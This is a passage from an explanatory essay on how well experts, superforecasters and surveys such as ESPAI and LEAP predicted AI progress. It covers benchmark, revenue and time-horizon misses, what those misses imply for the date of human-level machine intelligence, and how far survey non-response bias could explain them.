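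His numbers come mostly from LEAP, the monthly panel on which he is a forecaster. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel gave. It scored 40% by the end of 2025. His end-of-2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, was 23%, also well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July.

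Forecasters also underestimated growth in METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Most expected the horizon at 80% success to be about three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached that in April. Superforecasters have not always expected the slowest progress, though. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

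Todd made his comparison in October, which biases it toward finding that forecasts were too slow. A December forecast that AI has already beaten counts as too slow immediately, but one that AI will miss can't count as too optimistic until the deadline passes. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the companies' revenue may prove too optimistic. He also doesn't score company leaders on the same questions as the others, so their ranking depends on his judgment of their public statements. Forecasters did not underestimate everything, since most expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now and Todd agrees that there has been none.

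### What the errors mean for the HLMI date

In 2023, researchers forecast that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem in 2050, three years after their date for HLMI, but AI solved one almost immediately. This suggests that researchers misjudge which tasks are hardest, and the HLMI date depends on the hardest task.

The forecasts missed in different directions for different kinds of work, so it doesn't follow that the HLMI date should move forward by 24 years. Reasoning and coding came sooner than forecast, while folding laundry came later than the 2016 respondents expected. Two other slow tasks on the 2023 list were writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference, which respondents forecast for 2042, and installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which they forecast for 2040. Even if AI could write such a paper next year, that might not mean it was any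 closer to installing the wiring.

Suppose a respondent thought in 2023 that machines had a 60% chance of mastering all desk work by 2040 and, independently, a 60% chance of mastering all physical work. Her probability of HLMI by 2040 would have been

0.60 × 0.60 = 36%

If she now became certain about the desk work, her overall probability would rise only to 60%, because she has learned nothing about the physical work. She might reasonably raise her probability for the physical work too, since AI that does research could help design better robots, but her reason would then be an argument about robotics, not the record of past forecasts.

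The HLMI forecast itself remains almost untested. The 2023 curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so if it has not arrived by the start of 2028, that will fit the curve and a forecast of 2100 equally well.

Accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust either. Epoch AI compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can also agree about benchmark scores and disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark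 scores reveal about progress towards AGI.

### A biased sample or a mistaken profession

When a survey's forecast turns out to be wrong, the error can come from who replied, from what the profession as a whole believed, or from both. In years,

published date − actual date = (respondents' date − all researchers' date) + (all researchers' date − actual date)

The error in a survey's forecast combines non-response bias and coverage error with the profession's own mistake, and the date of an event shows only the total. For the unsolved mathematics problem, the survey's date was 2050 and the event came in 2026, a total error of 24 years. If respondents were typical, the profession was also 24 years out. If enthusiasts were more willing to reply, as critics suspect, the whole profession's date might have been 2060, which is 34 years out, and the bias would have brought the published forecast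 ten years closer to the truth. If skeptics were more willing to reply, the profession might have said 2040 and been only 14 years out.

The size of an error can still limit how much of it non-response could explain. Suppose the 2023 respondents gave, on average, a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2026. If skeptics were up to twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the average for all the invited researchers was at most

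(2 × 0.10) / (2 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 18%

The average forecast across the whole profession could have been 50% only if some researchers were at least nine times as likely to reply as others, far beyond the ratios that other surveys suggest. The profession may therefore have been somewhat less skeptical than the survey showed, but it probably did not expect the result. When forecasts miss by only a little, such as two or three years on a history essay, this reasoning cannot distinguish non-response bias from a real error in the profession's judgment.

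Other groups provide indirect evidence that accuracy doesn't depend only on how representative a sample is. Nearly 90% of the superforecasters whom LEAP invited agreed to join, so non-response can't be the main reason that they underestimated progress. The AI Digest participants were self-selected and plainly unrepresentative, yet they came close on most of the benchmarks.

In the 2023 survey, respondents from the two original publication venues and those from the four added ones gave dates about a month apart for when AI would prove publishable theorems. People in several parts of the field evidently made the same misjudgment, at least those who reply to surveys.

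Researchers at the leading companies may be an exception, since Field and colleagues found them less skeptical than academics, and Todd's comparison suggests that the companies' leaders made more accurate forecasts. But there are probably too few of these researchers to have moved ESPAI's average by more than a point or two, so a perfectly representative survey would probably still have been wrong about mathematics.

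The two kinds of error need different remedies. Following up a random sample of non-repliers would correct the first, and including a few tasks expected within a couple of years would later show whether the non-repliers had forecast any better. No change in sampling can correct the second, part of which may come from how ESPAI assigns its questions. Each respondent gets four of the 39 tasks at random, whatever their specialty, so a researcher who works on robot arms may have to say when machines will prove theorems. Asking specialists in automated proof would show whether the profession lacked the knowledge or the survey asked the wrong researchers.
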